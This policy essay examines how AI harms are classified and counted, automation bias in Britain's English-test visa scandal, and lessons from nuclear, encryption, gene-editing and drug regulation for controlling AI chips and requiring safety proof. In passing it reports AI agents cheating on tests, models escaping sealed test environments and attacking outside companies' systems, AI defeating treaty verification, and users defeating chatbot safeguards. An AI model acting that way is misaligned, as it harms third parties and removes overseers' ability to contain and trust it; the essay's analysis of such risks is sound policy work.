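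In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023), the AI researcher David Krueger thinks that dividing AI's existential risks ("x-risks", or threats to humanity's survival) into accidents and misuse is itself harmful. Krueger argues that "accident" suggests something nobody could have predicted, and so excuses developers who should have known better. "Misuse" suggests a villain who wants a catastrophe, but almost nobody wants to destroy the world. Krueger expects something in between, in which fairly selfish people under competitive pressure accept some risk to everyone in return for a large benefit to themselves.

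Several researchers replied that calling something an "accident" doesn't excuse anyone. John Wentworth associates the word with obvious dangers that nobody dealt with, as in industrial accidents. Rohin Shah pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. He thinks the word "structural" does excuse companies, because it suggests that no particular organisation was at fault. Krueger agreed that this was a good point, but worried that blaming developers leads people to think that more careful developers would be enough, even though competition will keep pushing developers to be less careful.

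Steven Byrnes defended the distinction between accident and misuse because newcomers who hear that an AI might kill people tend to assume that somebody ordered it to, even after repeated explanations. He argued that people need a term for cases in which those who switched the AI on did not want the result. But he agreed that the two categories do not cover everything. In a war with advanced AI on both sides, everyone might die in the crossfire even though each AI did what its own generals wanted.

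Rob Bensinger raised the case of a would-be dictator who cannot control the AI that was supposed to seize power. Bensinger counts it as an accident, because what the dictator wanted makes no difference if the AI won't do it. The two-way test supports this, since a kind person who switched on the same AI and couldn't control it either would have caused much the same disaster.

Krueger's complaint is strong against the word "accident", which covers both careless and careful developers. As Seb Farquhar noted in the same discussion, harm that is negligent but unintended falls between the two categories. The complaint is weaker against the idea of an inherent failure, which excludes negligence by definition. But it does point to a weakness in the standard of reasonable care, because skipping a precaution can come to look reasonable if every company in an industry skips it. An American appeals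 court faced this problem in 1932, when it held the owners of two tugs liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radio to receive weather warnings, even though most tugs at the time carried none. The standard has to be what a careful company could do, which may be more than any company is doing.

### What the counts of AI harm measure

Nobody has counted how many AI harms are stewardship failures and how many are inherent failures, but two research groups have sorted AI harms into similar categories.

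*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) collects 1,612 risks from 65 documents that classify the dangers of AI. It codes each risk by its cause (people, an AI system, or something else) and by whether it is intentional, meaning an expected outcome of pursuing a goal. It attributes 39% of the risks to people, 41% to AI systems, and 20% to other or ambiguous causes. It classifies 34% as intentional, 35% as unintentional, and 31% as unclear. These shares exclude the nine documents and about 200 risks that the project added in December 2025, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025).

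The law firm Burges Salmon, in its summary *MIT living AI Risk Repository*, gives the figures for cause and intent together. Adding up its rounded percentages across the stages of a system's life gives roughly this picture:

| Cause | Intentional | Unintentional | Intent unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 23% | 11% | 6% |
| AI system | 9% | 21% | 12% |
| Other or ambiguous | 2% | 5% | 12% |

The coding does not support reading the top row as stewardship failures and the middle row as inherent ones. Slattery and colleagues recorded each risk as the source document presented it. The project counts a poor choice of training data as a human cause, but the resulting bias can just as easily appear in a document as an AI cause. The 41% therefore includes many risks that a careful developer could remove.

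The percentages also measure only how often authors write about a risk, so a danger that has never occurred counts as much as one that occurs every day. To see what has happened, researchers use the AI Incident Database, a non-profit collection of reported harms and near misses. When a program sorted 988 of its incidents into the same categories, it attributed 699 (71%) to AI systems and 281 to people.

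That proportion is already changing. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* covers a later set of 1,600 incidents, and its classification program labels about half of them intentional. The share of incidents attributed to people rose every year from 2021 to 2025, as fraud became more common and more of the reports involved systems that generate images, voices and video. This doesn't mean that AI systems were behaving better, because a wave of deepfake scams lowers the share of every other kind of harm even if the number of those other harms stays the same.

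CSET's study sorts incidents by how the harm happened. Hoffmann derived six mechanisms from more than 200 cases in the AI Incident Database, then checked them on a random sample of 200. The last column of the table applies the definitions used here.

| Mechanism | Example | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Harm by design | Apps that make fake nude images | Neither, since nothing failed |
| Misuse | State-backed hackers using ChatGPT to write deceptive emails | Stewardship |
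| Attack on an AI system | Users wording requests so as to defeat a chatbot's safeguards | Often shared, since many weaknesses have no good repair |
| AI failure | Police arresting the wrong person after a false face match | Either, or shared |
| Failure of human oversight | A driver not noticing that the car's autopilot has made a mistake | Usually shared |
| Integration harm | A working system that does damage in the setting where someone put it | Mostly stewardship |

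Integration harm is the least familiar of the six. In 2016 Chicago's police began using microphones that detect gunfire. An evaluation published in 2024 found that over the following six years the system led to about 70 dispatches a day, twice as many as before. Officers took longer to reach people who had phoned for help, and were less likely to make an arrest. This could happen even if the microphones worked properly. The city could have estimated beforehand how much police time the alerts would take.

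In the random sample, AI failures contributed to 89 of the 200 incidents, more than any other mechanism. In another 48, Hoffmann could not tell whether someone had misused an ordinary model or had built a system to do harm, because outsiders can rarely see which model a system runs on. The remedy depends on which it was, since the developer is at fault for harm by design and the user for misuse. One incident can involve several mechanisms, so the counts do not add up to 200.

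Not all of the 89 incidents are inherent failures. Hoffmann defines an AI failure as an error, a malfunction, a loss of performance or a biased output, whether or not people took reasonable care. The examples are mostly systems that did their job badly, such as COMPAS and the Arkansas algorithm. Hoffmann concludes that either existing testing methods are inadequate or developers and deployers do not apply them properly. The failure may be inherent in the first case and is a stewardship failure in the second. The sample does not show how common each is, but Hoffmann also observes that organisations keep using AI for purposes it cannot yet reliably serve, which suggests a good deal of negligence.

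Misalignment hardly appears in the incident counts. The automatic sorting placed 261 incidents under system safety, and 253 of them involved a system that was not capable or robust enough. That leaves at most eight for everything else under that heading, including AI that pursues its own goals. Authors discuss this risk far more than reporters do. Such goals account for 7% of the risks in the repository, and 48% of the documents mention them.

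The gap does not show that the authors are wrong. Journalists can see a wrongful arrest, but they are unlikely to hear of an AI agent that cheated on its tests inside a software company. The database depends on press reports, and Hoffmann warns that it overrepresents harms that attract attention. Simon Mylius, who built the automatic sorting, is trying to correct for the noise with methods from disease surveillance, according to TIME. Until someone succeeds, the counts are better evidence that a kind of harm occurs than of how common it is.

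### Automation bias and the English tests

Failures of human oversight are the hardest to classify, because the person's mistake is failing to catch the machine's. Hoffmann's main example comes from Britain, where in February 2014 the BBC showed test centres selling passes in an English test that many foreign students took to get a visa. Stand-ins who spoke good English sat the speaking test, and an invigilator read out the answers to the multiple-choice paper. Educational Testing Service (ETS), the American organisation behind the test, then used voice-recognition software to search its recordings for voices that appeared under several names. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, cancelled visas based on the results.

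In Hoffmann's account, the software flagged 97% of the recordings as suspicious, and human reviewers then confirmed more than half of them despite this obviously strange result. The National Audit Office's *Investigation into the response to cheating in English language tests* (2019) gives a different sequence. The software flagged 88% of about 66,000 tests taken in Britain and abroad. Two trained listeners checked each flagged recording. They confirmed 58% of the flags and had at least some doubt about the rest. ETS then adjusted some results to match the pattern at the test centre. It declared 58% of the British tests invalid, meaning it saw clear evidence of cheating, and 39% questionable. Hoffmann's 97% is the sum of those two groups.

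Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when one should question it. Hoffmann thinks it probably influenced the listeners, together with anchoring, the habit of staying close to the first answer one sees. The corrected figures weaken this explanation, since the listeners rejected two in every five flags and so were not just approving whatever the software produced. They may still have agreed with it too often. ETS could have checked this by mixing in recordings of people known to be honest and counting how many the listeners condemned, but it used neither a pilot nor a control group.

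A human check removes a system's errors only to the extent that the human judges independently. An expert hired by the National Union of Students estimated that the software could be wrong in up to 20% of cases and the listeners in up to 30%. At those maximum rates, the software would wrongly flag 200 of 1,000 honest candidates. If the listeners judged each recording afresh, they would wrongly confirm 30% of those flags, leaving 60 innocent people accused. If they simply followed the software, all 200 would be accused.

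The evidence of automation bias is stronger for the Home Office. For two years it cancelled the visas of people whose tests ETS had classed as invalid, without any expert assurance that the voice evidence was sound. Officials visited ETS and listened to some recordings, but the National Audit Office saw no evidence that they had considered whether ETS had misclassified anyone. It also found oddities that they had not investigated. For example, 100 of the people accused of using a stand-in in the speaking test had scored below the level required for study, although a fluent stand-in would probably have scored higher.

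The number of innocent people who suffered is still disputed. In 2016 an expert for the Home Office put the false accusations at well under 1%, partly by assuming that an error rate from a pilot with a different test applied to this one. In 2019 a parliamentary group, the APPG on TOEIC, called the affair an immense injustice. The Upper Tribunal disagreed in *DK and RK* (2022). It found no good reason to think that the process had generally misidentified people, and held that the evidence was "amply sufficient" to require an answer from anyone accused. The National Audit Office considered large-scale cheating likely but the data too weak to show its exact extent. At least some of the accused were innocent. The Home Office analysed the first 385 appeals it lost and found that in 17% of them, about 65 cases, the person had proved that they had not cheated.

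Even if the tribunal is right about the accuracy of the list, the Home Office did not know in 2014 how accurate it was. The wrongful accusations were a shared failure by the two-way test, because either error-free software or careful officials with the same software would have spared most of the people wrongly accused. Careful officials would have asked for a trial on known voices and given each student a fair chance to reply before cancelling a visa. The officials could have ordered that trial in 2014, when nobody could have produced error-free software.

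Telling people to be more careful does not always work well. Hoffmann cites research in which explanations meant to help people judge an AI system's output sometimes made their biases worse. People who knew little about AI relied on it too much, while people who knew more distrusted it too much and made less accurate decisions. Sometimes the supervisor has good reasons to go along with the machine. Before prescribing certain drugs, doctors in many American states must consult a database that includes a score for the patient's risk of misusing opioids. Some fear losing their licence if they appear to prescribe too freely, so they follow the score even when a patient in pain needs the medicine.

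Supervisors may also have too little time to intervene. In many of the crashes that American road-safety investigators examined, the car's autopilot handed control to the driver less than a second before impact. A driver who had watched the road throughout might have braked earlier, but people are bad at monitoring a machine that rarely fails. Designing the car to hand over control sooner would help more than adding another warning to pay attention.

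## Limiting who can obtain a technology: nuclear weapons, encryption and gene editing

One way to prevent misuse is to keep a technology from the people who might misuse it. Governments have tried this with nuclear weapons and encryption, and in the 1970s biologists agreed that no one, including themselves, should do certain genetic experiments. The results differed mainly because some things are much easier to withhold than others.

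### Nuclear weapons

The first and boldest plan to control nuclear weapons came in June 1946, when the American delegate Bernard Baruch asked the United Nations to create an authority that would control the world's uranium and run every plant able to make bomb material. The United States would give up its bombs once the authority was working, and no great power could veto the punishment of a country that broke the rules. The Soviet Union, which had no bomb yet, wanted the Americans to destroy theirs first and refused to give up its veto. The plan stalled within months, and in 1949 the Soviet Union tested its own bomb.

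The scholars Hatz reviews disagree about why the Baruch Plan failed. Zaidi and Dafoe blame the early Cold War, too much secrecy, American political manoeuvring and worries about sovereignty. Boudreaux and colleagues stress that the Soviet Union saw the plan as a way to make American dominance permanent. The order of the plan's steps supports their view, since only the United States would have had bombs during the transition. Boudreaux and colleagues infer that rivals will also reject any AI agreement that locks in one country's lead.

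The IAEA, founded in 1957, had a more modest job. It grew out of President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" proposal, which offered countries help with civilian nuclear technology if they promised not to use it for weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, extended this exchange to most of the world. The five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967 could keep their weapons, though they promised to negotiate disarmament. The other members gave up the right to build nuclear weapons and accepted inspections. Boudreaux and colleagues think the superpowers could agree to this because each was by then vulnerable to the other, and neither wanted more nuclear states.

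Vermeer judges that Atoms for Peace, which shared civilian nuclear technology, probably sped up the spread of weapons, even though it also produced much of today's system of control. India, for example, made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.

Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, far fewer than President Kennedy feared, and South Africa dismantled the six warheads it had built. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is only part of the reason, according to the September 2026 essay in Foreign Affairs. South Korea and Taiwan stopped their programmes because the United States threatened to withdraw military support and offered protection and trade if they complied. Sweden and Switzerland found the bomb too expensive. Argentina and Brazil stopped pursuing it after they became democracies, and Israeli aircraft destroyed the Iraqi and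 Syrian programmes. India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea were determined enough to withstand the pressure and built nuclear weapons.

This correction is fair, but inspection is still useful. A government can press another country to stop a weapons programme only if it knows about the programme, and fissile material makes the programme easier to detect.

### Why inspectors can track fissile material

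Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the kind that can sustain an explosive chain reaction, and weapon designers usually want about 90%. Because the two main kinds of uranium behave almost identically in chemical reactions, a plant has to separate them by their tiny difference in weight, typically by spinning uranium gas in thousands of centrifuges. Plutonium, the other bomb material, hardly exists in nature, so someone has to make it in a reactor and extract it from intensely radioactive fuel.

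The IAEA assumes that a country could make a bomb from 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or from 8 kilograms of plutonium. Producing that much enriched uranium takes about six tonnes of natural uranium. Inspectors can therefore look for a bulky raw material, a large plant and a radioactive product.

At a declared plant, inspectors work rather like auditors. They add what the plant has received to its opening stock, subtract what it has shipped, and compare the result with what they measure. If a plant starts with 500 kilograms, receives 200 and ships 150, it should hold 550. If the inspectors measure 546, they have to find out whether someone has taken 4 kilograms or the scales were slightly off. They also seal containers, install cameras and wipe surfaces with cloths that pick up microscopic particles of uranium.

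The accounts are weakest at the largest plants. If a plant processes 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and its measurements are off by 1%, the error is 80 kilograms, enough for ten bombs. Accounts also don't cover undeclared sites. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme alongside its inspected facilities until 1991. Afterwards, the IAEA obtained wider rights to look for undeclared work in countries that agreed. Its inspectors now carry out about 3,000 checks a year at more than 1,300 facilities, according to the Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), a Swedish research centre on disarmament.

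What states can check also affects what they agree to ban. According to Daley's *Proving the Negative* (2026), the difference between Washington and Moscow over a complete ban on nuclear tests in early 1963 came down to the number of inspections allowed each year on each other's territory. The Americans wanted seven and the Soviets offered three, and they never agreed. The treaty they signed that summer banned tests in the air, in space and under water, which each side could detect from a distance, but not underground tests.

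### Encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The US government classed strong encryption as a munition, and companies needed a licence to export it. Controlling exports was practical when encryption was done by machines that armies and embassies bought, but much less so once any home computer could run an encryption program.

In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email. People posted it on the internet, and it soon spread abroad. The US government opened a criminal investigation of Zimmermann in 1993, though a conviction could not have removed the copies already in circulation. It dropped the investigation three years later without bringing charges.

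The rules also treated a program on a disk differently from the same program in a book. In 1995 MIT Press printed PGP's source code, the form of a program that people can read. Volunteers in Europe scanned more than 6,000 printed pages of a later edition and rebuilt the program from them. In 1996 a federal judge in California ruled that source code is speech protected by the Constitution. By then the government was trying to stop people from sharing knowledge and had few lawful ways to do it.

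The controls had more effect on companies that sold products. For years American firms could readily export only software with short keys, typically 40 bits long. Such a key has 2<sup>40</sup>, or about 1.1 trillion, possible values, and in 1995 a French student with access to many computers found the right one in eight days. Each extra bit doubles the work, so that method is impractical against a 128-bit key. Foreign customers could buy stronger encryption elsewhere. Researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States in 1999, and the government lifted most of the restrictions the following year. The controls slowed the spread of strong encryption in ordinary products, but they did little to stop a determined user.

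The US government also tried to control encryption through hardware. In 1993 it announced the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls while the government kept a way to recover the keys. Officials could have counted the chips and known who made them. But controlling a physical part achieves little if people can do without it. Few people wanted the chip, and free software did a similar job on an ordinary computer.

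### From Asilomar to the gene-edited babies

In the early 1970s biologists learned to splice DNA from one organism into another. Some worried that a common gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape from a laboratory and infect people. In July 1974 a committee led by the biochemist Paul Berg published a letter asking colleagues around the world to put off the most worrying experiments. About 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in February 1975 to decide what to do next.

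They agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter precautions for experiments they judged more dangerous. The least risky experiments needed only ordinary laboratory hygiene. Riskier ones required sealed equipment and bacteria so weakened that they would die outside the laboratory, and a few experiments remained off limits. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these ideas into guidelines that scientists had to follow to receive its grants.

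The pause held without anyone controlling a scarce material, because the scientists knew one another, expected to do their experiments later, and mostly needed public money that a funder could withdraw. The NIH had much less power over private companies, which could choose whether to follow the guidelines. It is hard to say whether the pause prevented any harm, since the experiments turned out to be much safer than people had feared.

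By 2018 the techniques were cheaper and far more people could use them. CRISPR, a method developed in 2012, lets a laboratory cut DNA at a chosen place using materials that many suppliers sell. He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, used it on human embryos to disable a gene that helps HIV enter cells. In November 2018 he announced the birth of twin girls, and a third child was born later. The scientific bodies that had warned against such work had no authority to stop it.

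In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and a fine of 3 million yuan, about $430,000, for practising medicine illegally. Two colleagues received lighter sentences. The authorities could have restricted the work through fertility clinics, since the team needed one to implant the embryos, but the court found that the team had forged the ethics papers. The sentence may deter other scientists, but it could not reverse the edits to the three children, who may pass the altered gene on to their own children.

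### Can chips do for AI what uranium did for the bomb?

People who want to limit access to AI usually propose controlling chips. The Peace Research Center Prague finds computing power more tangible than the other main ingredients of AI, data and algorithms.

1. Limits on access hold when a technology needs a scarce physical input that inspectors can monitor.
2. Advanced chips are such an input for AI.
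3. Therefore governments can control who has AI by controlling chips.

The first premise is too strong. Nuclear weapons need such an input, and four determined countries still built them outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty or after leaving it. Powerful states also have to want the limit enough to enforce it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 study of how states could check each other's AI projects, notes that members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand surprise inspections of one another but have never done so. A weaker claim is easier to defend, namely that limits are likely to fail when nobody can monitor anything. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal verification system, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme after signing it.

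The second premise has considerable support. A few factories, chiefly in Taiwan, make nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, and developers use thousands of them at a time. If each chip and its share of the cooling draws 1.5 kilowatts, a data centre with 100,000 chips needs 150 megawatts, the output of a small power station. Such a data centre may be easier to spot than a centrifuge plant, which uses little electricity and can fit inside an ordinary industrial building.

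Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Google DeepMind, bases a proposal on this similarity. Under the "Secure Chips Agreement" in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), members would export large quantities of the best chips only to countries that an international agency had found compliant with its safeguards. These countries could buy as many as they liked. As in the nuclear treaty, they would accept inspection in return for the technology. Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", which Hatz also describes, adds a promise to share the benefits of AI widely.

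Chips are a less convenient thing to control than uranium in several ways.

| | Bomb material | Advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Amount a project needs | Kilograms, with a minimum set by physics | Thousands for the largest models, but fewer for a given ability as methods improve |
| How inspectors recognise it | Radiation and traces on surfaces | Serial numbers, sales records and the power use of large sites |
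| Sign of forbidden use | Uranium enriched far beyond what most reactors need | None in the chip itself, which can run permitted and forbidden programs |
| What the project leaves behind | One bomb, and the next needs more material | Weights that anyone with access can copy |

The last row shows the most serious difference. A second bomb needs more uranium, but a trained model can be copied, and the developer needs the enormous data centre mainly for training. A model with a trillion one-byte weights fits on a one-terabyte portable drive, and a thief might need only one or two servers to run it. A thief with few chips can run only a few copies at once, but an agreement about chips can't replace good security at the companies that hold the weights.

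More efficient training weakens the premise more slowly. If a project needs 10,000 chips this year and better methods cut that number to a third each year, it will need about 1,100 chips in two years and 370 in three. By the third year, inspectors who watch only sites with more than 1,000 chips would miss it. They could lower the threshold, but they would have to visit many more sites, most of them harmless. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists this among the problems of deciding which chips to watch, along with developers who spread one training run over many places and the difficulty of defining an AI chip.

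AI chips also reach buyers who are not allowed to have them. The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, and American prosecutors have since charged several people with smuggling them.

These weaknesses narrow the argument's conclusion but do not defeat it. Governments may be able to control who is among the first to build the most capable models, but permanently preventing others from gaining a given ability is much harder. A delay could still be valuable if people used it to prepare, for example by fixing software that a new model could help criminals attack.

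### How states might check the chips

In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) draws on more than 50 years of nuclear verification under more than a dozen agreements to argue that inspection could work for AI. The claim covers only AI development that uses very large numbers of specialised chips. Baker argues that if states prepare, they could reduce the problems of verifying such projects to a level that nuclear inspectors have managed before.

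The preparations are demanding. Engineers would have to develop secure and affordable ways to check what a chip has been doing without exposing its owner's secrets. States would also need to set up a partial inspection system early, so that they could complete it quickly if they later wanted a strict agreement. Baker does not claim that they will want one, and an AI treaty would need more than verification.

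The hardest part of checking compliance is protecting secrets. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) cites a dilemma described by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman: a country has to reveal enough to show that it is keeping an agreement, but what it reveals may help a rival in a war or an arms race. A nuclear inspector can often learn what matters by measuring a sealed container, but an inspector who could read everything that passed through an AI chip might be able to copy the model.

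*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes six layers of checks to reduce this problem. One relies on security features inside the chips, two on monitoring devices attached to them, and three on people, including whistleblowers. A cheat would have to get past several layers at once. But some of the devices do not exist yet, and no one has seriously tried to defeat some of the others.

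*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that states move nearly all AI chips into declared facilities, where inspectors could monitor their use or confirm that they were switched off. It argues that today's chips have too few security features for less intrusive checks, and that the only alternative would be to destroy the stockpiles. If that is right, Baker's conclusion applies to future equipment, and an agreement signed now would require much more intrusion than most governments accept in peacetime. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also warns that a country with a very capable AI might use it to defeat the checks.

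### The criticism of 2026 and the replies

The Foreign Affairs essay treats nuclear history as a useful place to start, but not as a template. Besides the problem of tracking AI, it argues that private companies lead the field, are driven by profit and move faster than governments can regulate them. Klyman and Piliero (2024) made a similar point about private actors two years earlier in *AI and the A-bomb*. An opinion piece in Mint calls the development of AI and that of the atomic bomb polar opposites, because the US government started the bomb project and oversaw all of it.

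Gibbons adds in War on the Rocks that the people in charge of nuclear weapons and AI answer to different authorities. An American president can order a nuclear strike alone, but voters choose the president, Congress can impeach, and officers can refuse an unlawful order. The head of an AI company who decides to release a dangerous model answers mainly to investors.

The former American diplomat Ivo Daalder draws the opposite lesson from the same difference. In *We Don’t Let Companies Own Nuclear Weapons. Why AI?*, he asks why governments leave AI almost entirely unregulated when the head of a leading company compares the most powerful systems to nuclear material. Private companies lead in AI under present law, which legislatures can change. In 1946 Congress gave the US government a monopoly over nuclear technology, and in 1954 it allowed private companies to own reactors under licence. Private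 ownership doesn't rule out international inspection, since inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention visit commercial chemical plants.

This reply shows that governments could take charge, but it doesn't show that they could do so without much disruption. In 1946 no bank or hospital depended on nuclear technology. Millions of businesses now use AI, which is why AI Frontiers objects to treating a general-purpose technology like a weapon. A limit that applies only to the largest training runs would avoid most of this disruption, but it would miss smaller models that later catch up with the largest ones.

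Another of the essay's objections is harder to answer. Recent incidents in which AI models escaped from test environments have done little visible damage, so they may not create the lasting political pressure that the bombing of Hiroshima did. Röhrlich's history of the IAEA shows that Hiroshima did not lead quickly to an agreement either. This weakens the objection, but it is hardly a reason to expect an agreement on AI soon.

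### Danger among those who are allowed to have it

The essay is also right that luck helped to prevent nuclear war. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a Soviet submarine came close to firing a nuclear torpedo at American ships. An American spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace, and the fighters sent to escort it home carried nuclear weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty later allowed five countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, to keep their nuclear weapons, so even perfect enforcement of the treaty would not prevent incidents like these.

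Limits on access to AI have the same gap, since they address misuse but do little about what a model does when its lawful owner runs it. Daalder reports that Anthropic found three occasions when its most advanced models broke out of a sealed test environment and attacked the systems of companies unconnected to the tests. No thief or hostile state was involved, and an inspector checking Anthropic's chips against an export agreement would have found no violation.

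States could also make access depend on behaviour. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* outlines a system for checking that every developer of the most advanced AI follows a "safety case", a documented argument that its system is safe enough. Governments could then enforce the rule through their control of chips, but they would still have to decide what evidence a developer must provide, which inspectors cannot determine by counting chips.

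## Requiring proof of safety before sale: drug formulations

For most of a century, governments have decided what evidence makers of medicines must provide. Since 1938, makers in the United States have had to show that a new drug is safe before selling it. Congress imposed this requirement after a medicine for sore throats killed more than a hundred people.

### The elixir of 1937

Sulfanilamide was one of the first drugs that could cure bacterial infections, and patients had taken it safely as a tablet or powder. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981), a US Food and Drug Administration history, describes how one company made a deadly formulation of it without changing the drug itself.

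In June 1937 a salesman for the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee reported that customers in the southern states wanted sulfanilamide as a liquid. The company's chief chemist, Harold Watkins, found that the drug dissolved in diethylene glycol, a chemical normally used as antifreeze. Its laboratory checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and smell, but nobody checked whether it was poisonous. The company sent out the first of 633 shipments of "Elixir Sulfanilamide" in early September.

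Diethylene glycol destroys the kidneys, and the victims, many of them children, were ill for one to three weeks. On 11 October the American Medical Association heard from doctors in Tulsa, Oklahoma, about several deaths, and its laboratory identified the poison. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) learned of the deaths three days later from a doctor in New York. By then the company had sent telegrams asking for the product back, but had not said that it could kill. The FDA insisted on a stronger message and assigned nearly all of its 239 inspectors and chemists to find the product. One of them found a bottle on a grave, where the family had left it with the dead man's other medicines.

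The searchers recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons. Those six gallons caused all the deaths, 107 according to the FDA's timeline and 105 according to a medical history, *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act*.

In 1937 it was legal to sell an untested or even poisonous drug. The FDA could seize the elixir only because the word "elixir" implied that the product contained alcohol, and it contained none. Ballentine writes that the agency would have had no authority to recover it if the label had said "solution". The company's owner, Samuel Massengill, denied all responsibility and said there had been "no error in the manufacture of the product".

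This was a stewardship failure by the two-way test. The substance itself was dangerous, and doctors and patients could not have made it harmless by using it carefully, but a careful manufacturer would not have used it in the drug. Medical journals had already reported that diethylene glycol damages the kidneys, and a few simple animal tests would have confirmed it, though Massengill claimed that nobody could have foreseen the deaths. Congress was also at fault because, according to the FDA, a bill to replace the old drug law had been stuck there for five years.

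The new law required the maker of a new drug to give the FDA evidence of its safety before selling it. The causal link that a historical analogy needs is unusually clear in this case. A cheap test would have revealed the poison, but nobody ran one because it wasn't required, and the law then made testing mandatory.

### Thalidomide and the law of 1962

A weakness of the 1938 law was that a company could start selling a drug if the FDA raised no objection within 60 days. In September 1960 Richardson-Merrell applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative that was already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA pharmacologist who reviewed the application, found the safety data inadequate and kept asking for more, which restarted the 60-day period each time. In November 1961 doctors in West Germany and Australia linked the drug to babies born with missing or shortened limbs. Eguiluz, Laukyte and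 colleagues (2025), in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights*, put the number of affected babies at more than 10,000.

McNeill (2017), in *The Woman Who Stood Between America and a Generation of 'Thalidomide Babies'*, credits Kelsey with helping to spare the United States. But the company had already given the tablets to more than a thousand American doctors to try on patients, as the law then allowed, and at least 17 affected children were born there.

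In October 1962 Congress required drug makers to prove that their drugs were effective as well as safe, according to *Keeping watch* in The University of Chicago Magazine. The FDA also had to approve each drug explicitly, so a company could no longer sell one just because the agency hadn't objected.

Thalidomide is harder to classify than the elixir. Its German maker was negligent. It did not test the drug on pregnant animals, though some companies already ran such tests, and it played down reports of nerve damage in adults. But even a careful company might have found nothing if it had tested only rodents, because rats and mice largely resist the drug's effect on the unborn. A duty to test therefore does not prevent harms that the chosen test cannot reveal.

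Requiring stricter proof can also reduce the number of new drugs. The economist Sam Peltzman calculated in 1973 that the number reaching American patients had fallen by more than half after the 1962 law. Some of the fall happened in other countries too, and Ballentine thinks the system encouraged medical research. Still, some patients must have suffered while waiting for a useful drug to be approved, and they are much harder to count than the people harmed by a bad one.

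### The same poison in 2022 and 2025

In October 2022 the World Health Organization (WHO) linked four syrups made by an Indian company, Maiden Pharmaceuticals, to the deaths of 66 children in the Gambia. WHO laboratories found diethylene glycol and a related chemical, ethylene glycol, in the syrups, although Indian officials said their own tests found neither. By January 2023 the WHO had reported more than 300 deaths in three countries from syrups contaminated with these chemicals.

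In 2025, children died in India itself, in the state of Madhya Pradesh, after taking a cough syrup called Coldrif. A government laboratory found that nearly half of the syrup was diethylene glycol, while the Indian limit is 0.1%. Officials had counted at least 17 deaths by early October, and the toll later passed 20.

Syrup makers normally use harmless solvents such as glycerine and propylene glycol. Diethylene glycol looks and tastes much the same and costs less, so a careless or dishonest supplier may deliver it instead. Manufacturers can detect the substitution by testing each delivery, but someone has to make sure they do. The Gambia had no laboratory of its own that could run the test. After the deaths there, India began to require approved laboratories to test cough syrup before export, but it did not extend this rule to syrup sold in India, such as Coldrif.

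These were clear stewardship failures, because every drug maker has known about this poison since 1937. They also show that approving a drug's formula does little good if nobody checks the medicine being sold.

### How approval works

A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States first tests it in the laboratory and on animals. If the results are acceptable, it gives the drug to a few dozen people, usually healthy volunteers, to look for harmful effects and find a tolerable dose. It then tries the drug on up to several hundred patients, and finally on several hundred to several thousand, many of whom receive an older treatment or a dummy pill for comparison. The company moves to a larger group only after the previous stage has given some assurance. It then submits its evidence to the FDA, and the burden is on the company to show that the drug's benefits outweigh its risks.

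Even a large trial can miss a rare harm. If a drug kills one patient in 1,000, the chance that a trial of 3,000 patients includes no such death is 0.999<sup>3,000</sup>, or about 5%. A trial without deaths can't quite rule out that rate, and at that rate 2,000 people would die if two million later took the drug. So companies must keep reporting harmful effects after approval, and the FDA can demand further studies or withdraw the drug. The painkiller Vioxx went on sale in 1999, and its maker, Merck, withdrew it in 2004 after a longer trial showed that it roughly doubled the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

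Approval is also specific to a product's ingredients, dose, manufacturing process and labeled uses, so a company that wanted to change the solvent, as Massengill did, would have to go back to the FDA.

### The proposals for AI

American AI companies still largely decide for themselves when a model is safe enough to release. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) contrasts this with the trials that drug companies must run under FDA rules. Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who won a Nobel Prize for work that led to today's AI, said in October 2026 that a similar process for AI "seems like the very least we should have" (*He Helped Create Modern AI*, Entrepreneur). The next month he called for companies to give an independent authority good statistical evidence that a model does more good than harm. He argued that thalidomide had shown that "releasing and then suing them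 isn't the right way to do it" (*'We would have been better off never developing it'*, Tom's Guide).

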